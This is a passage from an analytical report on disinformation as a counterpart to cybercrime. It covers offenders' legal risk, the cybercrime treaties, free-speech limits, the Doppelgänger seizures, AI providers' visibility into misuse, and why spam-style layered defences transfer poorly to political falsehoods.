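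*Information Attacks on Democracies* distinguishes two kinds of political knowledge. Common political knowledge is what people broadly agree on, such as who the rulers are, how elections work and that votes count. Contested political knowledge is what they disagree about, such as how high taxes should be. Democracies need both. Parties compete by offering different answers to contested questions, but they can compete peacefully only if everyone accepts the rules and the result.

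Autocratic rulers, by contrast, want everyone to know who is in charge but not how many other people want change. Before the Arab Spring, Tunisia's government made citizens support it in public, so opponents could not tell how numerous they were. Facebook let them find out, and mass protests followed. Democracies are in danger when information turns common knowledge into contested knowledge, for example by making people doubt an election result. Farrell and Schneier use this difference to explain why the same flood of false stories can stabilize the Russian government and destabilize the American one.

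According to the theory, disinformation can do harm without changing any votes. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 50,000 votes, and after the polls close, a false story claims that officials destroyed ballots. The story can't change any votes, but if many of the losing candidate's supporters believe it, they may refuse to accept the winner, and the next election will be harder to hold. By this standard, it could do more damage than a story that moved 1,000 votes, too few to change the result.

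The theory also partly answers the problem with extending "integrity" to public knowledge, which was that someone has to decide what the public should believe. Farrell and Schneier want to protect only the shared understanding of how the political system works, which involves far fewer beliefs and doesn't require an official view on taxes or wars.

Even that list can contain errors. If officials really did destroy ballots, a journalist who proved it would also turn common knowledge into contested knowledge, but would be doing the public a service. Investigators can't tell an attack from an exposure by its effect on common knowledge alone, so they still have to establish whether the story is true. Farrell and Schneier say that attacks by insiders are as dangerous as attacks by foreigners, which brings back the problem of a security agency investigating the government's opponents. Their theory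 also explains why doubts about an election matter but gives no way to measure how many doubters a democracy can survive.

### Who decides what counts as disinformation

An agency that wants to count or repair the harm must first decide which content to include, and some philosophers doubt that the usual labels are suitable for this. Habgood-Coote, in *Stop Talking about Fake News!* (2019), argues that academics and journalists should give up the terms "fake news" and "post-truth". People use "fake news" for satire, invented stories that earn advertising money, biased reporting and any report they dislike, so it has no stable meaning. English already has words for each of these things. Politicians also use the term to tell their supporters not to believe a news organisation.

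His target is "fake news", not "disinformation", and his first argument applies poorly to the latter. MediaWell's research review *Defining "Disinformation"* (2019) reports that scholars largely agree on using intent to separate disinformation from misinformation. But intent is hard to establish, so MediaWell suggests that it may be best to discuss the two together. Fraud investigators also have to prove intent, but they can start from a payment and trace it to someone who gained from it.

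The argument that the term "fake news" can be used as a weapon also applies to "disinformation". In a later reply to critics, *Fake News, Conceptual Engineering, and Linguistic Resistance*, Habgood-Coote points to censorship laws that governments in many countries justified by the need to fight "fake news", including another round during the coronavirus pandemic. A government could put "disinformation" in the title of such a law instead. A minister who calls an accurate report disinformation also gains a liar's dividend, and an official list of disinformation incidents would make the accusation sound more authoritative.

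The objection that judgements of falsehood are political doesn't apply to all of them, since a message that gives the wrong date for an election is false whatever the reader's politics. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by recording the specific claim, the evidence against it and what they know about its author, and by leaving the author's intent blank when they don't know it. Readers can't see these judgements in a total of "disinformation incidents". Adding up stolen dollars also involves judgements, but it doesn't require taking a side in a political argument.

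## What risk the people behind disinformation run

Mazurczyk and colleagues say that scams, extortion and theft became less risky for offenders when they moved online. Prediction 5 applies this to disinformation. In the formula for expected return, risk reduces the attacker's return by q·L, where q is the chance of punishment and L is the attacker's loss if punished.

Before a court can punish someone, investigators have to identify them, their conduct has to be illegal, the authorities have to be able to reach them, and a prosecutor has to bring a case and win it. If i, u, a and g are the chances of these four things, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, then

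q = i·u·a·g.

If any of the four is zero, so is q. Fraud is illegal almost everywhere, so u is close to 1 and a fraudster's risk depends on the other three. Much disinformation is lawful, which makes u zero, so q is also zero however good the detectives are.

### Why online fraud seldom leads to punishment

Suppose a man abroad takes £200 from each of 1,000 people in Britain. He has stolen £200,000, but each police force sees only a few small losses, if the victims report them at all. None of these losses justifies an investigation in another country. The UK Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) reports that over two-thirds of fraud cases have an international element, and that only 3% of frauds in which victims lose money involve losses of £10,000 or more. It adds that organised criminals regard fraud as "a low-risk, high-reward activity".

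The Home Office estimates that individuals in England and Wales suffered over 4 million frauds in the year to September 2025. Courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the same year, about one for every 1,100 offences.

That ratio is not the same as q, because one fraudster can commit hundreds of offences. If each offence separately carried a 1-in-1,100 chance of a sentence, someone who defrauded 1,000 people would have a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/1,100)^1,000, or about 60%, of receiving at least one. But the chances are not separate, since an offender in a country that won't cooperate is safe however many people he robs. If everyone behind the international cases were out of reach, all the sentences would come from the remaining third of offences, roughly one for every 370. (These are rough figures. Many sentences concern frauds from earlier years, and courts also deal with frauds against businesses,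 which the 4 million leaves out.)

Fraud prosecutions have had an average conviction rate of 82% over the past five years, but their number has fallen by 56% since 2015. A fraud case now takes over 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 days for the average crime. The Home Office partly blames the growing volume of digital evidence, so moving online may protect offenders even when the police know who they are. There are some signs of recovery. The National Crime Agency reports that open fraud investigations across UK law enforcement rose by 75% over three years, and convictions rose by 27%.

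The latest official charge rate for fraud is not yet available to compare with other crimes. The police replaced their fraud reporting service in December 2025, and the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) postpones its fraud chapter. Of other recorded offences with a victim, 7.3% led to a charge or summons. That rate isn't directly comparable with the figure of one in 1,100, because it counts charges instead of sentences and excludes unreported crimes.

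Individual countries have limited power over offenders abroad. RUSI's *The War on Fraud*, a commentary from a British security think tank, argues that the real problem is the lack of an international system for cooperating against fraud, and suggests that an existing cybercrime treaty might provide one.

### What the cybercrime treaties cover

Two treaties list computer crimes that their members agree to punish. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, has 82 member countries. The UN adopted the newer treaty in December 2024, and its text appears in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

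Neither treaty contains an offence of spreading disinformation. Both cover forgery and fraud but define them narrowly. Forgery means producing inauthentic data so that people will treat it as authentic "for legal purposes". Fraud requires that someone lose property and that the offender intend to gain financially.

The UN treaty's definition of fraud comes close to covering disinformation. It includes online deception about "factual circumstances" that makes a person act, or fail to act, in a way they otherwise would not. A false message that persuades someone to stay home on election day fits this description, but it isn't fraud under the treaty because a vote isn't property and the sender made no money from it.

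The table applies the two lists of offences to five kinds of false content.

| False content | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Invented good news that lets a manipulator sell shares to late buyers | Arguably fraud | Fraud |
| A forged court order, sent to a platform to get a critic's account removed | Forgery | Forgery |
| An invented story on a cloned newspaper page | Possibly copyright infringement | No offence |
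| A false voting date, posted from the author's own account | No offence | No offence |
| A faked intimate image of an adult | No offence | Probably no offence |

The last entry is uncertain because the UN treaty covers sharing intimate images without consent but defines such an image as a recording of something that was private at the time. An AI-generated image may not fit that definition, since it doesn't record anything.

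The treaties could still help a government that has made disinformation a crime at home. Both require members to let their police preserve and seize data when investigating any crime committed through a computer. The UN treaty also provides for countries to share electronic evidence of "serious crimes", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that set this penalty for "fake news" could ask other countries for a critic's messages. Those countries could refuse if the request looked like political persecution, and the treaty rules out any interpretation that would permit suppressing free expression.

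Russia proposed the UN treaty and wanted it to cover much more speech. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia asked for it to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but got a treaty on hacking and fraud. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), 96 countries had signed it by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. The United States has not signed.

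The list of offences may grow, because UN members will meet in January to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol, which Propp sees as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments disagree about what part civil society groups may play in the treaty's meetings. The groups most likely to object to new speech offences could therefore have little say.

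### National laws and EU sanctions

Some national laws do punish falsehoods directly. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to send a message that the sender knows is false, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm to people likely to see it. The man who posted that the city's water was poisoned might be guilty if he meant to terrify people, but someone who lies about a candidate to win votes probably would not be.

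The UK's offence of foreign interference, created by the National Security Act 2023, suits influence operations better. Prosecutors have to show a link to a foreign power, misconduct such as a threat or a misrepresentation, and either an intention to interfere with something like an election or recklessness about doing so. Using a false identity counts as misrepresentation, and presenting true facts in a misleading way can count too. The offence resembles the EU's definition of FIMI, which also depends more on manipulation than on falsehood. It applies to acts committed abroad, but a contractor in Moscow is as hard to arrest as before.

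Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 is much broader. It punishes people who spread a false statement of fact when they know, or have reason to believe, that it is false and likely to harm the public interest. The public interest includes public confidence in the government. Penalties are higher for those who use bots or fake accounts. Ministers can also order people to post a correction or remove a statement, and the courts become involved only if someone appeals.

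The European Union relies on sanctions, which need no trial. Its member governments can jointly freeze a person's assets in the EU, ban them from entering and forbid anyone there to pay them. In October 2024 they created a separate sanctions scheme for Russian "hybrid" activities, including information manipulation. In 2025 they used it against two German bloggers living in Russia, and against John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer living in Moscow whom researchers have linked to DC Weekly.

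The EU also suspended the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and later suspended others. Enforcement has been slow. In late 2026 France's media regulator was still sending Meta, Telegram and X formal notices to block the accounts of sanctioned Russian media and individuals. The December edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) explains that the platforms had either ignored the regulator's earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money.

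### Free speech and the misuse of "fake news" laws

American law protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to hold a military medal. The leading opinion held that speech doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, and distinguished such lies from lies told to obtain money, which the government may punish as fraud. The two cybercrime treaties draw nearly the same line between fraud and other lies, based on whether anyone is after property.

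Even lies about how to vote are hard to punish in the United States. In 2023, a jury convicted Douglass Mackey over 2016 posts telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

In 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, but the federal government fined him millions of dollars for disguising the number the calls came from.

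The European Convention on Human Rights allows more restrictions on speech, provided that they have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". But the falsehood of a statement isn't always enough to justify a conviction under the Convention either. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Ukraine had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper during an election. The newspaper reported that President Kuchma had died. The man had not produced the forgery himself, and the court noted that the Convention doesn't forbid people to discuss information merely because they strongly suspect it is untrue. Someone who forges a newspaper and distributes it widely would have a weaker case.

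These limits protect some liars, but they exist because governments also call accurate reports false. In March 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces. A court then imprisoned the opposition politician Ilya Yashin for a broadcast that discussed Russian troops' killing of civilians in Bucha. In Singapore, ministers have repeatedly used their correction orders against opposition politicians and independent news sites.

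A law against falsehood can therefore raise q for the wrong people. Journalists and opposition politicians publish under their own names and live within reach of the police, so i and a are both close to 1 for them. Both are lower for a covert foreign operation, which is anonymous and abroad. If a government raises u for everyone, most of the extra risk therefore falls on its critics.

### Doppelgänger and the seized domains

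Doppelgänger is the best test of what a determined government can do to a foreign disinformation operation. From 2022, its operators published fake articles on copies of the websites of newspapers such as *Bild*, *Le Monde* and *The Guardian*. Many of the articles argued that sanctions on Russia hurt Europeans or that Ukraine didn't deserve support. The operators also ran sites under invented brands.

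Investigators identified the companies behind the operation fairly quickly. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based research group, and the Swedish non-profit Qurium exposed the cloned sites in September 2022. By the end of that year, Meta had attributed the operation to two Russian firms, Social Design Agency and Structura. The EU sanctioned both in July 2023, and the US Treasury followed in March 2024. In the formula, i had reached 1 for the firms and some of their managers.

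On 4 September 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing a batch of Doppelgänger's web addresses, including imitations of *The Washington Post* and Fox News. According to its court filing, the companies worked under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in President Putin's administration. The department did not accuse anyone of lying. It relied on two other grounds:

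- **Trademark law.** The cloned pages displayed the newspapers' names and logos without permission.
- **Money laundering law.** People under US sanctions may not buy services from American companies. The operators had sent money from abroad to pay for web addresses in the United States, and sending money into the country to further such a violation counts as laundering.

These grounds avoided the constitutional problem, because a court could approve the seizures without deciding whether any article was false. But they worked only because the operators had copied real newspapers and paid American suppliers. Prosecutors would have had much less to use against a Russian site with an invented name, registered through a company outside the United States.

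The operation continued after the seizures, registering its sites again under new domain endings, according to Boutemeur and colleagues, whose report covers the year from July 2024. The seizures added to its running costs. If a replacement address and its hosting cost $50 (an invented figure), 100 seizures cost the operators $5,000 and some working time, which a government that wants the campaign to continue can easily afford.

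Publicity may even have helped the contractors. Internal documents leaked from Social Design Agency in 2024 show that its staff collected Western reports about their work and presented them as signs of success. When a client can't measure whether a campaign changed minds, the firm can cite a foreign ministry's alarm as evidence that it did. Exposure can therefore let the firm charge more, whereas a fraudster gains nothing when the police publish his name.

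Because of the sanctions, the named managers can't safely travel to Europe or keep money there. This may deter other contractors with property or customers abroad. It is hard to tell how many, because there is no record of the firms that turn down such work.

### Who can be punished

The people behind disinformation face very different risks, depending mainly on where they live and for whom they work.

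| Who | Can investigators identify them? | Can the authorities reach them? | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State employee abroad | Occasionally by name | Only if they travel | Little |
| Contractor abroad | Often, at least the firm | Only if they travel | Foreign assets and suppliers |
| Domestic politician or influencer | Usually already known | Yes | Damages, occasionally office or liberty |
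| Lone profiteer | Sometimes, by following payments | Depends on the country | Advertising income; prison if it is fraud |

State employees run the least risk, because their government ordered the work and won't hand them over. In 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of China's national police over a campaign to harass dissidents in the United States and elsewhere. The charges included detailed allegations about fake social media accounts, but the officers were in no danger of arrest while they stayed in China.

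Operators lose this protection when they go abroad. OpenAI described Rybar's plans for Africa, which included an election interference team and the option of inflaming protests in Madagascar. Local police could arrest a team working there. Libya, for example, detained the Russian political operative Maxim Shugaley in 2019 and held him for more than a year. Local staff also risk arrest, and some, like the researchers "Dark Clark" recruited, may not know who they work for.

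Domestic politicians and influencers are easy to find, and the people they lie about can sue. The November edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that Alvise Pérez, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, must pay €20,000 for sharing a man's name and photograph on Telegram and linking him, without evidence, to carrying explosives. British election law has long banned false statements about a candidate's personal character, and in 2010 a court removed the MP Phil Woolas from his seat for making them about an opponent. The risk comes mostly from lies about identifiable people. Usually nobody can sue a politician who invents a statistic about immigrants or vaccines, because the lie harms no particular person.

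Influencers who take foreign money are in theory safer than the people who pay them, but only because they can say they didn't know where the money came from. On the day it announced the Doppelgänger seizures, the Justice Department charged two employees of RT with secretly funding an American media company that paid well-known commentators. It did not charge the commentators, several of whom said they had been deceived. The charges concerned money laundering and failure to register as foreign agents, so again prosecutors did not have to prove that a video was false.

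The risk a lone profiteer runs depends mostly on how they make money. Someone who spreads false news to move a share price commits fraud and leaves trading records. The owners of the Veles websites, by contrast, mainly risked losing their Facebook pages and advertising accounts.

The change in risk also depends on what each of these people would have done before the internet. Soviet intelligence often needed someone inside the target country to place its material. In 1980 a French court imprisoned the journalist Pierre-Charles Pathé, whose newsletter the KGB had secretly helped to fund. A contractor can now do similar work from Moscow, so that risk has dropped almost to zero. Prediction 5 therefore holds for foreign operators, much as it does for fraudsters who work across borders, but it fails for domestic politicians. Those whose lies were lawful already faced no risk, and the rest are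 at least as easy to identify online as they were in print.

### What AI companies can see

AI can raise or lower the chance, i, that a fraudster or propagandist is identified, depending on where the model runs. If they use a hosted model such as ChatGPT, every request goes to a company's computers, where investigators may read it. They can avoid this by running a freely available model on their own machine.

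OpenAI's account of China's "cyber special operations" shows how much the provider of a hosted model can learn about its users. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. One of the plan's six parts was to send Japanese politicians complaints about her immigration policy from email accounts made to look like those of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

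The status report included a hashtag that the operators had launched, meaning "right-wing symbiont". The hashtag was rare enough that OpenAI's investigators could search for it and find the campaign's posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One X account that used it in November had been insulting a Chinese dissident and a human rights group in January, which connected the campaign to earlier harassment. Social media companies can see what an account posts, but the status report also contained the plan, its claimed results and evidence of a likely employer.

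Other reports described the organisation itself. The user mentioned 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, and more than 100 tactics. In one case, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. In another, they forged documents from an American county court to get a social media account removed, but didn't complete the attempt. The forgery would probably be a crime under both cybercrime treaties, unlike most of the posts.

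The operators faced little legal risk. OpenAI closed the account and published its findings, but it can't arrest anyone, and the user's employer was a police force. The platforms seem to have done more damage to the campaign. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had no more than four views each.

The operators also used Chinese models on their own machines. If the user had edited the status reports with one of those models, OpenAI would not have learned any of this.

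A careful operator would compare the benefit of using a hosted model with the possible loss from being discovered. Suppose using ChatGPT is worth an extra $1,000 to an operation and carries a 5% chance of exposure. The risk is then worth taking only if the operation would lose less than $20,000 by being exposed. Weaker models edit reports well, so ChatGPT added little and the user was probably just careless. As free models improve, hosted ones will offer less extra value, and AI companies will increasingly catch only careless operators and those with little to lose from exposure.

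AI affects this risk in other ways. An operation that needs fewer staff because of AI has fewer people who might talk to a journalist or leak its files, as someone at Social Design Agency apparently did. But automation leaves new traces, such as the model's notes that DC Weekly published by mistake.

### The American cutbacks

The United States did more than most countries to expose and prosecute foreign operations, but since 2025 it has ended much of that work. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign agent laws only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The same month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency suspended staff who had worked on election disinformation. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation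 in April, and in August the Director of National Intelligence announced she would wind down the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

The administration justified the closures mainly by saying that this work had led officials to press platforms to remove Americans' lawful opinions. That concern has some basis, but it is a much weaker reason for closing units that traced foreign money and fake accounts.

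The administration has also acted against people who counter disinformation. In December 2025 it barred several Europeans from the United States, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the heads of groups that study online hate and disinformation. A year later, EU DisinfoLab still listed "US attacks on counter-disinformation" among its newsletter's main topics.

The trademark and money laundering laws behind the Doppelgänger seizures are still in force, so such operations are no more lawful than before the cutbacks. But fewer officials are now assigned to find them, and charges are less likely when an operation is found, which lowers both i and g. AI companies have taken over part of the detection, as with "Dark Clark", but they cannot seize domains, freeze bank accounts or charge anyone with a crime.

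## Which defences against cybercrime carry over

Prediction 6 is that layered defence will reduce disinformation to a tolerable level, as it did with spam. Whether it can do so depends on why it worked against spam.

### The four layers

In computer security, layered defence means that an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another. A company may lock its server room, put a firewall on its network and train its staff. *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI* proposes four layers of defence against disinformation.

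| Layer | Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | The platform's operator | Detect false content and automated accounts, limit their spread, verify news sources |
| Internet provider | The company that connects the user | Block domains verified as sources of disinformation, as providers already do with phishing |
| Device | A browser or app | Flag deepfakes and AI-written text, compare suspicious news with trusted sources, warn users before they share it |
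| User | The reader | Learn to recognise disinformation, and use the checking tools that journalists use |

The layers would share information. A platform could mark a video as questionable for the browser to examine further, and a browser that found a fake could report it to the platform. Mazurczyk and colleagues want each layer to look for different signs of deception, so that a fake that gets past one doesn't get past them all. They acknowledge that some users may find these tools invasive, since the browser has to analyse everything they read. Their remedies, such as encryption and adding random noise to data, protect what the browser sends elsewhere but don't help someone who doesn't want software evaluating what they read.

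Because browsers encrypt most traffic, an internet provider can usually see which site a customer visits but not which page. It can block a site that imitates a newspaper, but it can't block one false post on Facebook without blocking all of Facebook.

### Why spam filters work

Spam filters depend on recipients mostly agreeing about what spam is. When thousands of people report the same message, the email provider can safely treat it as spam for everyone else. Reports of false political posts are much less reliable, because people also report true posts that annoy them, and those who believe a false story have no reason to report it.

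Spammers also leave technical traces. They send the same text to millions of addresses, often from infected computers, and forge sender details that a mail server can check. A filter can detect these traces without understanding the message. Some disinformation leaves similar traces, but a politician who lies from her own account leaves none. Looking for repeated text may not help either, because sincere readers copy invented stories exactly, so a filter that removes such a story will mostly remove posts by people who believed it.

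The recipient of a misfiled email can still find it in a folder, but the harm from wrongly restricting a political account can be impossible to correct after the vote. In November 2026 EU DisinfoLab reported that Meta had restricted candidates' and campaigns' accounts in Brazil and the United States in the final weeks before elections. Meta employees acknowledged in internal messages that the restrictions had hindered President Lula's accounts, although the company denies favouring either side. Automated systems also kept accounts organising the "No Kings: Vote Early" demonstrations from reaching their followers. These weren't necessarily failures of disinformation filters, but they show the harm any automated filter can do when it makes a wrong decision.

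Finally, hardly anyone thinks pill sellers have a right to email strangers, but people disagree about political email. In 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent the committee's messages to spam folders because of their politics. Most disinformation that worries governments is political, so the people who filter it should expect such disputes regularly.

### The base-rate problem

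When disinformation is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Mazurczyk and colleagues note that many detectors of older kinds of disinformation have high reported accuracy. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 posts are disinformation and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of the posts of each kind. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 disinformation posts and wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 others, so about 16% of its 59,000 flags are right.

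In general, if d is the share of posts that are disinformation, t the share of disinformation that the detector catches and f the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = d·t / (d·t + (1 − d)·f).

Spam filters had a much easier task because spam was so common. It made up 69% of all email in 2012, according to Symantec. The table applies the same hypothetical detector to spam and disinformation.

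| Per million messages | Disinformation (1%) | Spam (69%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 9,500 | 655,500 |
| Wrong flags | 49,500 | 15,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 98% |

The detector would have to reduce its false alarms from one in 20 honest posts to about one in 940 for 90% of its disinformation flags to be right.

Adding a second detector can make this better or worse, depending on how the two are combined. Suppose the second is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If either detector can remove a post, together they catch 9,975 of the 10,000 deceptive posts but also wrongly remove 96,525 others, so only 9% of removals are right. If both must agree, they catch 9,025 and wrongly remove 2,475, so 78% of removals are right. Security engineers usually prefer the first arrangement because an intruder then has to defeat every barrier. Requiring agreement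 is safer for political speech, though it misses more disinformation. It also helps only if the detectors make different mistakes, which is a good reason for the variety that Mazurczyk and colleagues recommend.

An unreliable flag is still useful for deciding which posts people should check. A reviewer who reads posts at random finds disinformation once in 100 posts, while one who reads only flagged posts finds it about once in six. But a platform that automatically removed every flagged post would take down about five honest posts for each deceptive one.

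### Detecting AI-generated content

Detectors tend to perform worse on fakes in circulation than on those in academic test sets. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on images, audio and video collected from social media and from users of a detection service. Freely available detectors did far worse than they had on older test sets. Commercial ones did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The fakes dated from 2024, and generators have improved greatly since then, so developers have to keep updating detectors to recognise fakes from new ones.

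Results for text are more encouraging. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that the best commercial detector seldom confused human and AI writing, while a freely available one did poorly. Articles should be easier to classify than social media posts because they give a detector more text to examine.

However, detecting AI writing doesn't show whether the writing is deceptive. Suppose that people use AI for 80% of disinformation and 40% of other posts, and that a detector identifies AI writing perfectly. If 1% of all posts are disinformation, only about 2% of the posts it flags will be. The flag becomes less informative as more honest people write with AI. The detector also can't catch deception that doesn't need AI, such as the email from a fake education authority that started the hoax in Peru.

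### Cutting off the money

Fraudsters need to collect money, so defenders can stop them at the point of payment. Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed spam from the email to the sale by visiting the advertised websites and buying goods. The sellers used many domains and hosts, but a few banks processed nearly all the payments. A seller can replace a blocked domain within minutes, but finding another bank that will accept card payments for counterfeit watches takes much longer.

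Governments can also give banks a financial reason to stop suspicious payments. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, so a bank that opens accounts for fraudsters loses money. Fraudsters don't pay for the reimbursement, but they earn less when banks stop more payments. The imaginary scam described earlier brought in $20,000 and cost $6,500, so it would lose money if banks stopped just over two thirds of its payments. The fraudster could respond by asking for cryptocurrency, which the British rules don't cover.

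Readers of political disinformation usually pay nothing, so there is no payment for a bank to block. Defenders can put pressure only on an operation's suppliers, such as hosting companies, domain registrars and advertising networks. This pressure can end an operation that exists to earn advertising money, but it mostly raises costs for one funded by a government, as the American seizure of Doppelgänger's domains did.

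Advertising is the most promising of these pressure points because fraudsters and propagandists both use it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks that their services create. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission found that millions of these advertisements had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that posted them in bulk. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated content to suggest that public figures had profited from an investment.

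The Commission suggested that Meta verify its advertisers' identities and share warning signs with banks. Verifying advertisers would also make it harder for an operation like Doppelgänger to buy ads, but sharing warning signs with banks would have little effect on it. Meta can still contest the Commission's findings.

Controls on political advertising are currently easy to evade. Meta has stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU, yet EU DisinfoLab reports that the group Funky Citizens found 437 of them on Romanian Facebook pages. Only 21 were labelled as political. The advertisements weren't necessarily false, but a platform that can't recognise political advertising is unlikely to notice when a foreign government buys it.

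### Acting on behaviour

The defences that carry over best are those that target behaviour, as the EU's definition of FIMI does, so nobody has to decide whether the content is true. The main example is removing networks of fake accounts. Investigators look for accounts that share devices or payment details, were created at about the same time, or repeatedly post the same links within seconds of one another.

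Several weak signs together can be strong evidence. If two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of matching on each of four independent traits, the chance that they match on all four is one in 100 million. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 5,000 pairs will still match by coincidence, but a group of 50 accounts would almost certainly not all match one another by coincidence. In practice the traits are seldom independent, since members of a real campaign group may join on the same day and post the same slogan. An investigator therefore needs evidence of concealment or common control as well as similarity.

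AI weakens some of this evidence. OpenAI could connect the "Fish Food" tweets because it had the prompt that produced them, but someone searching X for copied text might have missed them. Rewriting a post does less to hide shared devices and payments.

Platforms can also make impersonation easier. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One reason was that X sold a "blue checkmark" that misled users about who was behind an account and exposed them to impersonation fraud. Another was that X's advertising archive was inadequate. Outside researchers need such archives to find suspicious campaigns.

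Mirza and colleagues note that major platforms publish reports on operations after removing their accounts. These reports let other companies search their own services for the same people. Exposure doesn't reliably deter the operators, since some contractors have used it to impress their clients. But an editor who has read that a think tank is fake may reject its next submission.

Analysts can also share records of disinformation operations, but existing collections are inconsistent. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* counts more than 18,200 reports in the EU's EUvsDisinfo database and 379 campaigns in Disinfodex, but other organisations' software can't easily read either database. The paper's open-source exchange, based on DISARM and STIX, was used to share more than 100 incidents. This test showed that the format works,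 but it did not measure whether anyone stopped a campaign sooner.

If one company identifies a malicious file and shares the details, every other company can block exact copies of it. Propagandists can get around a similar block on a false story by having AI reword it, but a domain or payment account is harder to replace. Shared records should therefore help most against an operation's infrastructure.

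### Preparing readers and adding notes

Training users is a weak defence even in ordinary cybersecurity. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested several kinds of training at a large American hospital system and found that trained employees were only slightly less likely to fall for simulated phishing. A government also can't make voters attend training, as an employer can with its staff.

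For disinformation, Mazurczyk and colleagues recommend a form of training called prebunking. It teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it, for example by explaining how a false choice between two options works. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short prebunking videos, some of them shown as YouTube advertisements. Viewers became somewhat better at identifying the techniques. The YouTube viewers answered only one question, soon after watching, so we can't tell from that trial how long the benefit lasts or whether the videos change what people believe.

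A more serious criticism is that some prebunking may make people suspicious of everything. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with prebunking games and concluded that players mostly became more likely to call any news false. Such players will score well on a test with only false headlines, so a trial has to include true headlines too.

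Even a good video has a limited effect if few people watch it. If it reaches 20% of voters and makes each of them a tenth less likely to believe a false story, belief in the story falls by only 2% overall. This may be worth the cost, because short videos are cheap to show, but it's a much smaller reduction than a good spam filter achieves.

Crowd-written notes add context to a post after it has appeared. On X, volunteers write the notes and others rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This rule addresses the unreliability of user reports, since one political side can't publish a note simply by outnumbering the other, but it also means that no note appears when the two sides can't agree.

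*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that people shared posts considerably less once a note was attached. The effect on a post's total spread depends on how early the note appears. Suppose a note halves all later sharing. If it appears after 80% of the shares a post would otherwise get, the total falls by 10%. If it appears after 20%, the total falls by 40%. AI could draft notes faster, but people with differing views would still have to rate them.

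### Labels and provenance

Labelling content as AI-generated can reduce trust in it even when it is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. This was apparently because people assumed that AI had written the whole article unsupervised. People can therefore take a label about how content was made as a warning that it is untrue.

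Missing labels can also mislead. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false ones without them. If honest companies label their AI images and propagandists don't, readers may similarly take the propagandists' images for real photographs.

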